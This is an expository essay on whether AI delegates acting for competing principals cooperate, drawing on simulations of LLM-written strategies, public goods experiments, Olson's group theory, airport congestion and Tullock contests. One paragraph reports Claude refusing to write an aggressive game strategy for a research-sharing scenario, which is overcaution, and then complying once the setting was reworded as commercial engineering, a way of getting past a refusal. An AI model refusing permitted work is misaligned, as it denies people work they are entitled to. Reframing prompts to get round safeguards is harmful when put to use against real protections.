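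The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation the users played four games in random groups, of 4 in one experiment and of 64 in another. Each user then looked at one other user and might copy that user's model and instruction, with a probability that rose with the difference in earnings. The pull was gentle. If one user was ahead by a tenth of the possible range, the user behind copied with a probability of about 52.5 percent and the user ahead with a probability of 47.5 percent. There was also a 0.25 percent chance per generation that a user's instruction changed at random, and the same for the model. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game and group size. These are the averages over the last 100 generations:

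| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here is the group's total payoff, placed on a scale from the lowest total possible in that game (0 percent) to the highest (100 percent). The large groups' 23 percent in the collective risk game looks better on this scale than it is, because a group of 64 in which nobody contributes still scores about 24 percent. The lowest total in that game comes from missing the target by one contributor.

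If users copied at random, about half would end up with Collective instructions, so the 40 percent share in small public goods groups means that Selfish instructions still had an advantage. Random changes also keep reintroducing Collective instructions, and these changes alone would hold the share at about 9 percent if the earnings gap were a twentieth of the range. The 9 to 19 percent share in large groups therefore doesn't show that a core of cooperators persisted.

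Users chose among models as well as instructions. In groups of 64, 65 percent of users in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game ended up with GPT under Selfish instructions. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84 percent ended up with Gemini, split almost evenly between the two instructions. Gemini's programs managed the stock well under either instruction, so the choice of model mattered more there than the choice of instruction. When Willis and colleagues made users respond four times as strongly to earnings, the Collective share in that game dropped to 12 percent, yet welfare rose to 94 percent. Cooperation therefore does not always fall when fewer delegates have cooperative instructions.

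The outcome depends a lot on how a model interprets an instruction to be selfish. In separate tests without imitation, groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish programs kept welfare fairly high in the public goods game, because those programs were more likely to start by cooperating. Groups of GPT's Selfish programs came close to the lowest possible welfare, even though users would have typed much the same request to both models.

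### Why small groups kept more cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large groups to group selection. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of Collective users, and these groups do so well that their members are worth copying even if Collective users in mixed groups lose out. If half of all users use Collective, a Collective user in a group of four has a 1 in 8 chance that the other three use it too. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 all use it is almost zero.

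This may not be the whole explanation. Groups form at random, so Collective and Selfish users meet the same mix of others on average. A Collective user can therefore do better on average only if its own behaviour improves what it gets from the group. When Willis and colleagues had each user play 16 games per generation instead of 4, which reduces the effect of luck, the Collective shares in groups of four barely changed, at 40, 19 and 54 percent.

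In a small group, a larger part of each contribution comes back to the contributor, though in this game not enough to make contributing worthwhile by itself. Influence over the others probably matters more. The program closest to the average of Claude's Collective programs for the public goods game always cooperates if at least half the others did in the last round, with a probability of 70 percent if at least a quarter did, and with a probability of 25 percent if hardly anyone did. In a group of four, one cooperator is a third of the players that each of the others responds to, enough to raise such a program's probability of cooperating from 25 to 70 percent. In a group of 64, one cooperator is less than 2 percent of those players and makes no difference.

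### How far the simulation carries

The results for small groups depend on how strongly users respond to earnings. The Collective share in small public goods groups was 53 percent with a quarter of the original response and 18 percent with four times the original. For groups of 64, the shares ranged from 23 to 36 percent under the weaker response and from 3 to 6 percent under the stronger one. However, welfare in the large groups did not exceed 26 percent in any version. The finding that large anonymous groups do badly is therefore much more robust than any estimate of how much cooperation survives in small ones.

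Willis and colleagues present their results as signs of risk, not predictions. Players had only two actions, could not communicate, and saw how many others had cooperated but not who. This rules out reputation and targeted retaliation, which probably makes cooperation harder than in many real markets. Users could also learn a peer's earnings and copy the peer's set-up for free. The model leaves out brand loyalty, switching costs and preferences apart from earnings, all of which could slow the decline or stop it partway. It therefore describes where imitation leads if nothing else intervenes, but gives little indication of how long a real market would take to get there.

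### When two delegates meet repeatedly

An earlier experiment shows how much depends on anonymity and numbers. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma between two players. The payoffs were the familiar 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. These are the average payoffs per round for two of ChatGPT-4o's instructions under the simplest prompt:

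| Own strategy | Against a cooperative strategy | Against an aggressive strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 3.00 | 1.55 |
| Aggressive | 2.09 | 1.81 |

Choosing between these two instructions is an assurance game, although each round is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperative instructions are the better choice if more than about 22 percent of counterparts have them, or about 9 percent for Claude. Under two more elaborate prompts, one of which had the model criticise and revise its strategy, cooperative instructions earned more against both kinds of counterpart, for both models. In the replicator equation, *C* − *S* would then be positive at every cooperative share, so that share would grow.

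The cooperative strategies mostly followed a version of tit-for-tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then repeats the other side's last move. An aggressive delegate gains in the first round, but retaliation hurts it in the many rounds that follow. Retaliation works here because only one other player could have defected. In a group of 64 where players see only totals, a delegate that stops cooperating in response to a defector also punishes the other 62.

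Part of the advantage may exist because the models wrote poor aggressive strategies. In a tournament against 11 standard strategies written by people, the models' aggressive strategies did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models were better at writing cooperative ones. Both models are now old, and a model better at exploitation could narrow or reverse the gap.

Claude frequently refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario in which a researcher could share findings with a colleague or hide them. When the experimenters changed the setting from academic science to commercial engineering but kept a similar structure, Claude complied. Such a refusal limits the supply of self-serving delegates only until a principal describes the task in a way the model accepts or finds another model that will do it.

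## Decay of cooperation among conditional cooperators

Cooperation can decline even in a group where most people want to cooperate. Economists have seen this since at least the 1980s in experiments with the public goods game introduced earlier. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each, which they can exchange for money. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each member of the group, including the contributor, and the contributor's own 0.4 is called the private return. If all four players contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44.

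A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing, but most people start much higher and then contribute less as the game goes on. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West combined the results of 237 public goods games with 17,940 participants. Players contributed an average of 49 percent of their tokens in the first round, and the average then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. At that rate, a ten-round game ends at about 27 percent.

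### Asking people what they would do

Someone who contributes little may be selfish, or may expect others to contribute little. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) used an experiment to separate these explanations. They had 44 students in Zurich first choose a contribution without knowing what the others would do. Each student then filled in a table stating how much they would contribute if the other three members of their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll selected one member of each group, who contributed the amount their table specified for what the other three had actually given. The students played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

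Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when others did. About 30 percent were free riders, who entered zero on every line. Another 14 percent contributed more as the others gave more, up to about half their tokens, and then contributed less. Only four of the 44 students matched the others exactly on every line. The conditional cooperators mostly gave the same as the others or somewhat less, and only 12 percent of their entries were higher. Fischbacher and colleagues therefore expected contributions in a repeated game to "spiral downwards", even though free riders were in the minority.

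### The arithmetic of imperfect matching

Suppose everyone contributes 0.7 times what the others gave on average in the last round, and the average starts at 12 tokens. It falls to 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 in the next round and keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose everyone also contributes 1.5 tokens regardless of what others do. The average falls more slowly and levels off at 5, because someone who sees the others give 5 contributes 1.5 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.

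| Round | Each gives 0.7 of the last average | Each gives 1.5 plus 0.7 of the last average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 5 |

The second case is partial unraveling. No one needs to regard defection as dominant in either case. Each player would earn the most money by keeping every token, but these players do not choose by money alone, and all of them would give more if the others did. Each reduction makes the next one attractive, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. If everyone matched the others exactly, the average contribution would stay at 12.

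The starting level has no effect on where the decline stops. If each person gives *a* tokens regardless, plus a fraction *b* of what others gave on average, the average settles at *a*/(1 − *b*). A group that started at 2 would climb to 5 in the second case.

### Testing the mechanism

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested whether imperfect matching causes the decline. Their 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten ordinary rounds, in groups of four that changed at random every round. In each round they stated what they expected the others to contribute and earned a little extra for being right. By their tables, 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Half the sessions began with the tables and half with the ten rounds. The tables looked much the same either way,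 so declining cooperation apparently did not change how people wanted to respond to a given contribution by others.

Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions. Expectations fell too, so Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to test whether growing pessimism caused the decline or resulted from it. Participants had revised their expectations only partway towards what they had just seen, so someone who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would next expect about 8.3. When simulated players revised their expectations this way but contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed near the starting level. When they revised their expectations the same way but followed the participants' actual contribution tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. Pessimism was therefore mainly a result of imperfect matching, although the slow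 revision of expectations affected the speed of the decline. Contributions fell much faster than in the laboratory when simulated players expected each round to repeat the last.

The average table amounted to giving 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 of what the others gave. By the formula above, contributions should settle at about 1.7 tokens. Free riders pull this average down. Based on the same figures, the remaining participants alone would give about 1.2 tokens plus 0.55 of what others gave, and would settle at about 2.8. Most of the fall from 8 tokens would therefore happen even without free riders.

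Exactly where contributions stop falling is less certain. When Fischbacher and Gächter gave every simulated player the average table, contributions levelled off towards the end, but real contributions kept falling. The simulation with individual tables reproduced this late decline. A floor calculated from average behaviour may therefore be too high. However, *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) notes that cooperation in repeated anonymous games rarely disappears altogether.

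The proportions were similar in at least one later sample. *The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2021), a brain stimulation study, included a group that received only sham stimulation. In that group, 53.6 percent were conditional cooperators and 21.4 percent were free riders, and average contributions fell from 4.93 to 3.14 over ten rounds.

### Chains of thresholds

A principal often has to choose one kind of delegate or the other, with no option in between. Conditional cooperation may then take the form of a threshold, which is the number of others who must switch before this principal does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed chains in which one switch triggers another in 1978, with riots as a leading example.

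Ten principals with cooperative delegates can all end up switching to self-serving ones, even if nine of them would have kept theirs had nobody else switched. This happens if the first principal switches whatever the others do, the second switches once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on to the tenth, who switches only after all nine others have. Each switch then triggers the next until no cooperative delegates remain.

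If the third principal's threshold rises from two to three and the tenth's falls from nine to eight, the average threshold is still 4.5. The first two principals switch as before, but everyone else now has a threshold of at least three, so eight cooperative delegates remain. A survey that measured only the average threshold would give the same result for both markets.

The eight could still switch, however. If one of them did so for an unrelated reason, perhaps because a provider discontinued a product, three principals would have self-serving delegates. That would lead the next principal to switch, and so on until all eight had switched.

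### Are the players just confused?

A rival explanation is that many players contribute by mistake and stop as they learn the game. If so, the decline is weak evidence about people's willingness to cooperate. Burton-Chellew and West tested this explanation by examining how easily players could learn from their own earnings.

A player's earnings depend on the player's own contribution and on everyone else's. If the private return is *m* and the group has *n* members, the share of the possible range of earnings that a player controls is

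(1 − *m*) / [(1 − *m*) + *m*(*n* − 1)].

With a private return of 0.4, this comes to one third in a group of four and 12 percent in a group of 12. A player with more control can see more easily that contributing loses money. If players learn from their earnings, contributions should fall faster in smaller groups and at lower private returns, and across the 237 games they did. Burton-Chellew and West also tried several explanations based on fairness or concern for the group, and none fitted the differences between games as well. (Willis and colleagues' simulated users kept *more* cooperation in small groups, but they copied others who earned more and did not have to learn from their own results alone.)

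They then ran an experiment in which 216 participants put coins into a "black box" and saw how many came out. Participants did not know that other people's coins affected the result, so they could not react to other people's selfishness. In groups of three with a private return of 0.4, average contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds. In groups of 12, or with a private return of 0.8, contributions ended at just over 50 percent. Learning alone can thus produce a steep decline, but it may take longer in some versions of the game. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) reports evidence that people can learn even under these harder conditions.

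*Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used the ordinary game and varied only what players saw after each round. The 616 participants in Lausanne played in groups, some of which saw only their own earnings and others only their groupmates' contributions. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster in the groups that saw earnings. Players could work out the average contribution from their earnings, so conditional cooperators in those groups still had something to react to. But conditional cooperation alone does not easily explain why contributions fell faster there than in groups that saw the contributions directly.

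The contribution tables are also disputed. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play with computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's generosity. The players still divided into conditional cooperators and free riders, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more. This suggests that some of the matching in the tables comes from a mistaken belief that matching earns the player more money.

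Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, repeated the comparison with a quiz that participants had to answer correctly before playing. They concluded that social preferences are the crucial factor when people play with humans, and that people may contribute to computers because of social norms. They classified only 2.5 percent of participants as confused in one experiment and 4 percent in the other.

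In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) considered these figures misleading. The 2016 experimenters had asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. The right answer is no, but 74 percent of participants in Wang and colleagues' second experiment got it wrong, even after passing the quiz. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) objected that there was no comparison group with a less thorough quiz, and that participants still contributed substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

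Two other findings are difficult to explain by confusion alone. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. The information had no significant effect on their tables or on their contributions in a repeated game. Some participants may have ignored it, but if ignorance were the main reason for contributing, the information should have made a visible difference. The second finding is that contributions recovered when the game restarted, which James Andreoni reported in 1988, as Fischbacher and Gächter recount. Players who had simply learned that contributing loses money would have had no reason to contribute again.

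Both processes are probably at work, but their relative importance remains unsettled. If people cooperate mainly because they misjudge the payoffs, a capable delegate could end that cooperation on the first day by explaining the payoffs to its principal. If they cooperate because they expect others to, explaining the payoffs would change much less, and principals' beliefs about each other's delegates would matter more.

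### From contribution tables to delegates

A contribution table is a simple delegate. The participant decides in advance how to respond to whatever the others do, and the table then determines the contribution without further input. A principal who sets up an AI delegate also decides in advance, but the settings may govern thousands of dealings before the principal reviews them. Unlike a player, whose mood can change from one round to the next, a delegate keeps the same disposition until someone changes it.

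Cooperation among conditional cooperators can decay even if no principal switches delegates. If every delegate gives 70% of what the others gave in the previous exchange, contributions fall from 12 to 2.9 in four exchanges, which might take seconds. A count of the delegates in use would show no change. Delegates that cooperate unconditionally would avoid this spiral, so cooperation would fall only as fast as principals replaced them.

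Providers can also set a delegate's response precisely, which nobody can do with a person's temperament. In the example where each participant gives 1.5 tokens regardless, raising the matched fraction from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise the resting level from 5 to 15. A modest change in a default setting could therefore increase contributions substantially, if principals kept the default.

People might not choose such generous settings themselves. Fischbacher and Gächter found that participants contributed more in live play than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds. They suggest that participants may have done so to encourage others to contribute. A delegate that followed its principal's table exactly would have given less than the principal would have in person.

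The comparison between tables and delegates is untested in several respects. Participants wrote their tables for a single decision and did not have to rely on them through ten paid rounds. Only the simulations applied the tables repeatedly. People might choose a more generous response if they knew it would shape a long series of dealings, or a more guarded one if they could not step in when others took advantage. The participants were also students who played for small sums and wrote their own rules, whereas a firm that buys a ready-made delegate may never see the delegate's responses to others written out. The experiments also did not measure how many rivals would have to switch before a principal gave up a cooperative delegate. That number determines whether a threshold chain starts and where it stops.

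## Group size and principals who bear their own agents' harm

The participants in these experiments each controlled one contribution and had an equal stake in the result. Principals can be much more unequal. A principal that bears enough of the harm from its own self-serving delegates has a selfish reason to restrain them, whatever its rivals do. The economist Mancur Olson used similar reasoning in 1965 to explain why some groups provide themselves with shared benefits and others don't.

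### Olson's three kinds of group

If a group of property owners wins a tax rebate, every owner benefits, including those who did none of the lobbying. An owner who pays for all the lobbying gets only part of the total benefit, but that part may still exceed the cost if the owner's estate is vast. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to make paying the whole cost worthwhile. Such a group will probably get the benefit without any organisation.

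In an "intermediate" group, no member gains enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether others contribute. Such a group may get the benefit, but only with some coordination. In a "latent" group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts to it. Olson thought that a latent group would provide nothing unless each member faced a separate reward for contributing or penalty for not contributing.

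The principals also share the benefit of a delegate's restraint. In the earlier example, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 10, one of *n* equal principals gives up 2 by holding back and avoids a loss of 10/*n*. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if there are fewer than five principals.

If one principal runs *m* of the ten delegates and the harm falls equally on all ten, that principal loses *m* each time one of its own delegates turns self-serving, so it restrains them once *m* exceeds 2. More generally, a principal that bears a share *s* of the harm restrains its delegates when *sh* exceeds *g*. This is the internalization condition, because economists say that someone "internalizes" harm to the extent that they bear it.

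If one principal runs three delegates and seven others run one each, the large principal keeps its three cooperative and the others choose self-serving ones. The large principal gets −7 per delegate and the others get −5, as with the earlier coalition of three. Unlike the coalition, the large principal doesn't need an enforced agreement, because it would gain 2 and lose 3 if it let one of its delegates defect. The others benefit most from its restraint, a pattern Olson described as exploitation of the great by the small.

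The number of principals therefore matters less than how the harm divides among them. If five principals have two delegates each, each principal gains only as much from restraint as it gives up. If one principal has six delegates and the other four have one each, the six stay cooperative. A principal with a single delegate can also bear a large share of the harm, for example if its whole business depends on the service that everyone else is slowing down.

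Ten equal principals would be an intermediate group if they could see the effects of a switch. The first to switch gains 1 but loses another 1 for each principal that switches in response, so two responses would make the switch a mistake. With a hundred principals and the same total harm, the first switcher loses only 0.1 for each response, and it would take 20 responses to make the switch a mistake. Each of the others would also lose only 0.1 from the original switch and might never notice it.

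### Group size and private return

The private return on a delegate's restraint is *sh*/*g*, the harm that the principal avoids suffering for each unit of gain it gives up. A principal meets the internalization condition when this return exceeds 1.

Adding people to a group can lower the private return, but doesn't have to. If a delay of fixed total length falls on twice as many users, each user bears half as much. But if a delegate posts a false product review, it can mislead each reader just as badly no matter how many there are, so the total harm grows with the group.

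In Willis and colleagues' simulation, group size and the private return changed together. The private return in its public goods game was 2/*n*, which is 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The decline in the share of users with Collective instructions, from 40 to 11 percent, therefore reflects both larger groups and a much lower private return. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to multiply contributions by 32 instead of 2 in the groups of 64, which would have kept the private return at 0.5.

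Experiments with people have separated the effect of group size from that of the private return. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of 4 and 10 with private returns of 0.30 and 0.75. Larger groups contributed less when the private return fell as the group grew, but they contributed no less when it stayed the same.

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, since groups of ten may be too small to show the effects of a large group. It reports 87 experiments with 1,908 students, most of whom played for extra course credit in rounds that lasted several days. At a private return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, size made no clear difference. Groups of 100 were still contributing roughly 30 to 40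 percent of their tokens in the later rounds, even though the software entered a zero for anyone who missed a round. But in groups of 40 with a private return of 0.03, contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds.

They suggested that people contribute in the hope that others will follow, and that this is more realistic when contributors need less from each of the others. At a private return of 0.30, someone who gives one token needs the others to give an average of 0.78 tokens to break even in a group of 4, but only 0.02 in a group of 100. In a group of 40 with a private return of 0.03, the others have to give 0.83, about as much as in the group of 4.

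Burton-Chellew and West's learning explanation fits these results equally well. By their formula, a player controls 44 percent of the possible range of earnings in the group of 4, 2 percent in the group of 100, and 45 percent in the group of 40 with the lower return. Players in the group of 100 may have kept contributing because their earnings hardly showed that contributing cost them money. The control share and the amount needed from others always rise and fall together, so comparing groups this way cannot distinguish the two explanations. A group of ten who had each already played about 60 rounds began a new 60-round game by contributing 51 percent and still gave 19 percent at the end, which counts against simple learning.

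Later experiments complicate the earlier results. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in small groups*, compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when the private return from contributing was low, but less when it was high. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, in *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, connected laboratories at four German universities to test large groups with very low private returns. Participants received €1.20 in each of ten rounds, which they could keep or contribute.

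| Group size | Private return | Total return to the group per euro | Average contribution | Contribution in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | €2.00 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 60 | 0.02 | €1.20 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 0.04 | €2.40 | 20.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 0.02 | €2.00 | 13.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.04 | €4.00 | 22.8% | 7.7% |

Weimann and colleagues concluded that, contrary to Olson, large groups can provide shared benefits even when each person's effect is tiny. Increasing the group from 60 to 100 raised contributions slightly, while doubling the private return raised them a lot. They proposed that people contribute more when the benefit of mutual cooperation is easier to see.

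The most useful rows to compare with the simulation are those for groups of 8 with a private return of 0.25 and groups of 100 with a private return of 0.02. In both, as in the simulated game, each contribution returns twice its value to the group as a whole. The average contribution was half as high in the larger groups, and the last-round contribution was less than a third as high. People therefore also cooperate less when the same total benefit is divided among more of them, though group size alone does not explain the drop.

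All these private returns were below 1, so people lost money on every contribution, at least in that round. The experiments show how people's willingness to cooperate at a loss varies with group size. If principals choose delegates only by their own earnings, and their rivals don't react, group size matters only through its effect on the private return.

### Airlines and the delays they cause themselves

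Airports offer a test of the internalization condition outside the laboratory. An additional flight at a busy hour delays other flights, and an airline with many flights bears part of that delay itself. *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (Brueckner 2002) showed that an airline with an airport to itself would take account of all the delay it causes, while airlines that share an airport would each consider only the delay to their own flights. With four equal airlines, each would ignore three quarters of the delay it causes, so a charge for each flight should cover only that part.

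Brueckner also looked at 25 of the most congested airports and found fewer delays where a few airlines operated most of the flights, with other causes of delay held constant. This fits the theory, but a comparison of 25 airports is fairly weak evidence. Airlines can also deliberately accept delays at their hubs, where they bunch flights together to give passengers short connections. Christopher Mayer and Todd Sinai found in 2003 that hub airlines bear most of the delay this causes. A hub can thus have long delays even if its main airline takes full account of them.

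Joseph Daniel had reached a different conclusion in 1995. He found that the dominant airline at Minneapolis–St Paul airport scheduled its flights much as if it ignored the delay they caused its other flights. In his model, a large airline chooses its flights first and many small airlines then adjust to them. In that case, the large airline should pay for all the delay each of its flights causes, just as a small airline should.

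*Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports* derives both results from one framework, in which the outcome depends on how the other airlines respond. In Brueckner's model, each airline takes the others' schedules as given, so cancelling a flight reduces congestion. In Daniel's, small airlines add flights when a large one cuts back, so the large airline gets almost no relief from congestion. Daniel's result holds only approximately if passengers do not regard the airlines as interchangeable, because a small airline's new flight is then an imperfect replacement for the cancelled one.

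Small airlines have filled such gaps in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration persuaded United and American to cut their flights at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and other airlines used the freed capacity, according to Resources for the Future's *Using the Price System to Reduce Airport Congestion*.

The internalization condition therefore needs a correction when rivals can use what a restrained delegate leaves behind. Suppose rivals take half of what it leaves, so that its restraint prevents only 5 of the 10 units of harm. A principal with three of the ten delegates then gives up 2 units to avoid 1.5, and would need at least five delegates to gain from restraint. If rivals take all of it, the principal would need every delegate in the market. This is mostly a problem where delegates compete for something scarce, such as requests to an online service or tables in a restaurant. It doesn't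 arise with false reviews, because a delegate that declines to post them doesn't make room for others to post more.

### Which principals are large enough

A household with one assistant bears almost none of the harm its assistant does to a large service. A company that runs hundreds of delegates on the same booking system might bear enough of the harm they do to have a reason to restrain them, but only if someone decides for all of them. If each department chooses its own delegates and answers only for its own results, the company behaves like many small principals.

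A marketplace owner, by contrast, earns fees on completed deals and gets none of what a self-serving delegate gains for its principal. It may therefore want to restrict such delegates even if it bears only a small part of the harm, as long as the trade this saves is worth more to it than the users who would leave in protest. A marketplace that earned most of its money from aggressive sellers could easily make the opposite choice.

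A provider whose model serves both sides of many deals seems to have the strongest reason for restraint, because much of the harm falls on its own customers. Suppose it serves six of the ten principals in the example and gives them all cooperative delegates, while the other four use self-serving ones. Its customers get −4 each, compared with −8 if all ten delegates were self-serving. But each customer still has a reason to leave, because any one of them could get −3 by moving to a rival that sells a self-serving delegate. If customers can change the delegate's setting themselves, they have the same reason to make it self-serving without leaving.

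The provider's incentive also depends on whether its customers' losses cost it money. A customer who loses a little in every negotiation because other people's delegates are pushy may not blame the provider, or may blame it for selling a delegate that is too soft.

### The costs of relying on size

A principal large enough to bear much of the harm its own agents cause may also be large enough to raise prices. Olson applied his analysis of groups to firms in a market, where holding back output raises the price for all sellers. If a 1 percent cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4 percent, and production costs are negligible, a firm with more than a quarter of the sales gains by producing less. A large airline may cut flights because it wants fewer delays or because it wants higher fares. Silva and Verhoef (2013) describe this market power as a second distortion, in addition to congestion.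 A firm that controlled many sellers' delegates would have the same reason to stop them undercutting each other as to stop them overloading a shared service.

Merging principals until one of them bears most of the harm its own delegate causes could thus reduce that harm but raise prices. Whether merging is worthwhile depends on how much harm the self-serving delegates were doing and how far prices would rise.

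Even a principal that controls every delegate has no selfish reason to avoid harm to people outside the market. If outsiders bear half of the 10 units of harm from each self-serving delegate, a principal with three of the ten delegates bears only 1.5 units per delegate. That is less than the gain of 2, so it makes all three self-serving. It would need at least five delegates before the harm it bore exceeded the gain. If outsiders bear nine of the 10 units, even a principal with all ten delegates bears only 1 unit per delegate and makes them all self-serving. Similarly, an airline with an airport to itself would take account of the time its flights spend queuing, but not of the noise over nearby houses.

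## Contests in which agents only change the ranking

A job applicant who beats a rival bears none of the rival's loss, however large. Contests for a fixed prize, such as a job, a university place or the top position in a search listing, therefore lack the check that can restrain a large airline at a crowded airport. They also fit the unraveling argument more closely than most other dealings between delegates. If an agent raises one applicant's chance of getting a job by ten percentage points, the other applicants' chances fall by ten points in total, because there is still only one job. Once every applicant has such an agent, these gains cancel out, but the applicants still pay for the agents.

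The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in 1976 about positional goods, whose value depends on how they compare with what other people have. A top listing, for example, is valuable because the other listings are below it. Robert Frank, another economist, studied positional externalities, the losses people cause others by improving their own relative position. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) mentions agents that polish résumés, compete for places or buy scarce tickets. These agents help their users and may disadvantage rivals.

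Jobs are positional partly because employers don't hire on salary alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that a firm doesn't keep lowering the salary until only one applicant is left. It chooses among the candidates, sometimes 250 or more, so each applicant needs to look better than the rest.

### The Tullock contest

In a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A contestant that puts in *x* units of effort against a rival's *y* wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs *c*, the contestant can expect to net

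100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *cx*.

One more unit of effort raises a rival's expected prize by about 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)², so adding effort is worthwhile until this gain falls to *c*, the cost per unit. If *c* is 1 for both rivals, each stops at 25 units. Each then spends 25, wins half the time and nets 25 on average.

If one rival gets an agent that halves its cost of effort, it puts in 44.4 units of effort and the other puts in 22.2. Each spends 22.2, but the rival with the agent wins two thirds of the time. If both get agents, each puts in 50 units at half the old cost, so the odds and the spending return to their original levels, but each rival puts in twice as much effort as it did originally.

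| Who has an agent | Total effort | Each rival's spending on effort | First rival's chance of winning | Net gains, free agents | Net gains, fee of 5 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 |
| Only the first | 66.7 | 22.2 | 2/3 | 44.4 and 11.1 | 39.4 and 11.1 |
| Both | 100 | 25 | 1/2 | 25 and 25 | 20 and 20 |

With a fee of 5, buying an agent is the dominant choice. A contestant who buys one gets 39.4 instead of 25 if the rival has none, and 20 instead of 11.1 if the rival has one. Both therefore buy and get 20 each, though they would have had 25 each without agents, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the agents were free, both would still adopt them, but neither would be worse off.

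The first purchase does little harm overall. The buyer gains 14.4 and the rival loses 13.9, partly because the rival reduces its effort. Most of the damage comes with the second purchase, when the second buyer gains 8.9 and the first loses 19.4. A ban after only one competitor had bought an agent would therefore leave that buyer worse off than before the ban, but better off than if both had agents.

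A high enough fee stops the process after one rival buys. At a fee of 15, the first buyer still gains, getting 29.4 instead of 25, but the second would get 10 by buying and 11.1 by staying out, so the choice is a game of chicken.

More rivals make the first purchase more tempting. With ten equal rivals, each spends 9 and nets 1 on average, so together they spend 90 to win a prize of 100. The first to halve its costs would win 53 percent of the time and net 27.7 on average before any fee. If all ten did so, each would again net 1, and a fee of 0.5 would take half of that.

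The provider collects a fee from every contestant. At least as long as contestants keep buying, it has less reason for restraint than a provider whose customers slow down each other's service.

### Where the extra effort goes

The extra effort does no harm beyond the fees if agents only change how applicants are ranked and nobody has to deal with the additional output. For example, a website might automatically rank listings by how well they match certain keywords, at almost no cost per listing.

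The contest is more wasteful when a person has to read the applications. If reading and assessing each unit of effort in the two-rival contest takes an employer 0.1 units of work, the employer's work rises from 5 to 10 when both applicants get agents. The applicants bear none of this burden. The employer can read less, but may then miss good candidates.

Other contests also produce something useful. In a competition to design a bridge, better tools may improve every entry, including the winner. If each additional unit of effort is worth 0.3 to the organiser, the 50 additional units are worth 15, more than the 10 the two contestants pay in fees. Each contestant would still be 5 worse off, so both would have reason to object to the change even though it helped everyone else.

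In the Tullock contest, spending on effort returns to its old level. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that spending can also rise when applications serve to demonstrate ability. Suppose that being recognised as able is worth 30, and that each unit of quality in an application costs an able applicant 1 and a less able one 3. The able applicant needs about 10 units to stand out, because a less able applicant would have to spend 30, all it could gain, to match them. If AI assistance cuts the unit costs to 0.6 and 0.9, deterring imitators takes about 33 units, so the able applicant's spending rises from 10 to 20 while the employer learns exactly what it would have learned before.

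In Vaccari's model, providers can profit from making imitation easier. When a tool gets better at helping less able applicants, able applicants have to produce more to stand out, so they buy more assistance.

### What happened when applications became cheap

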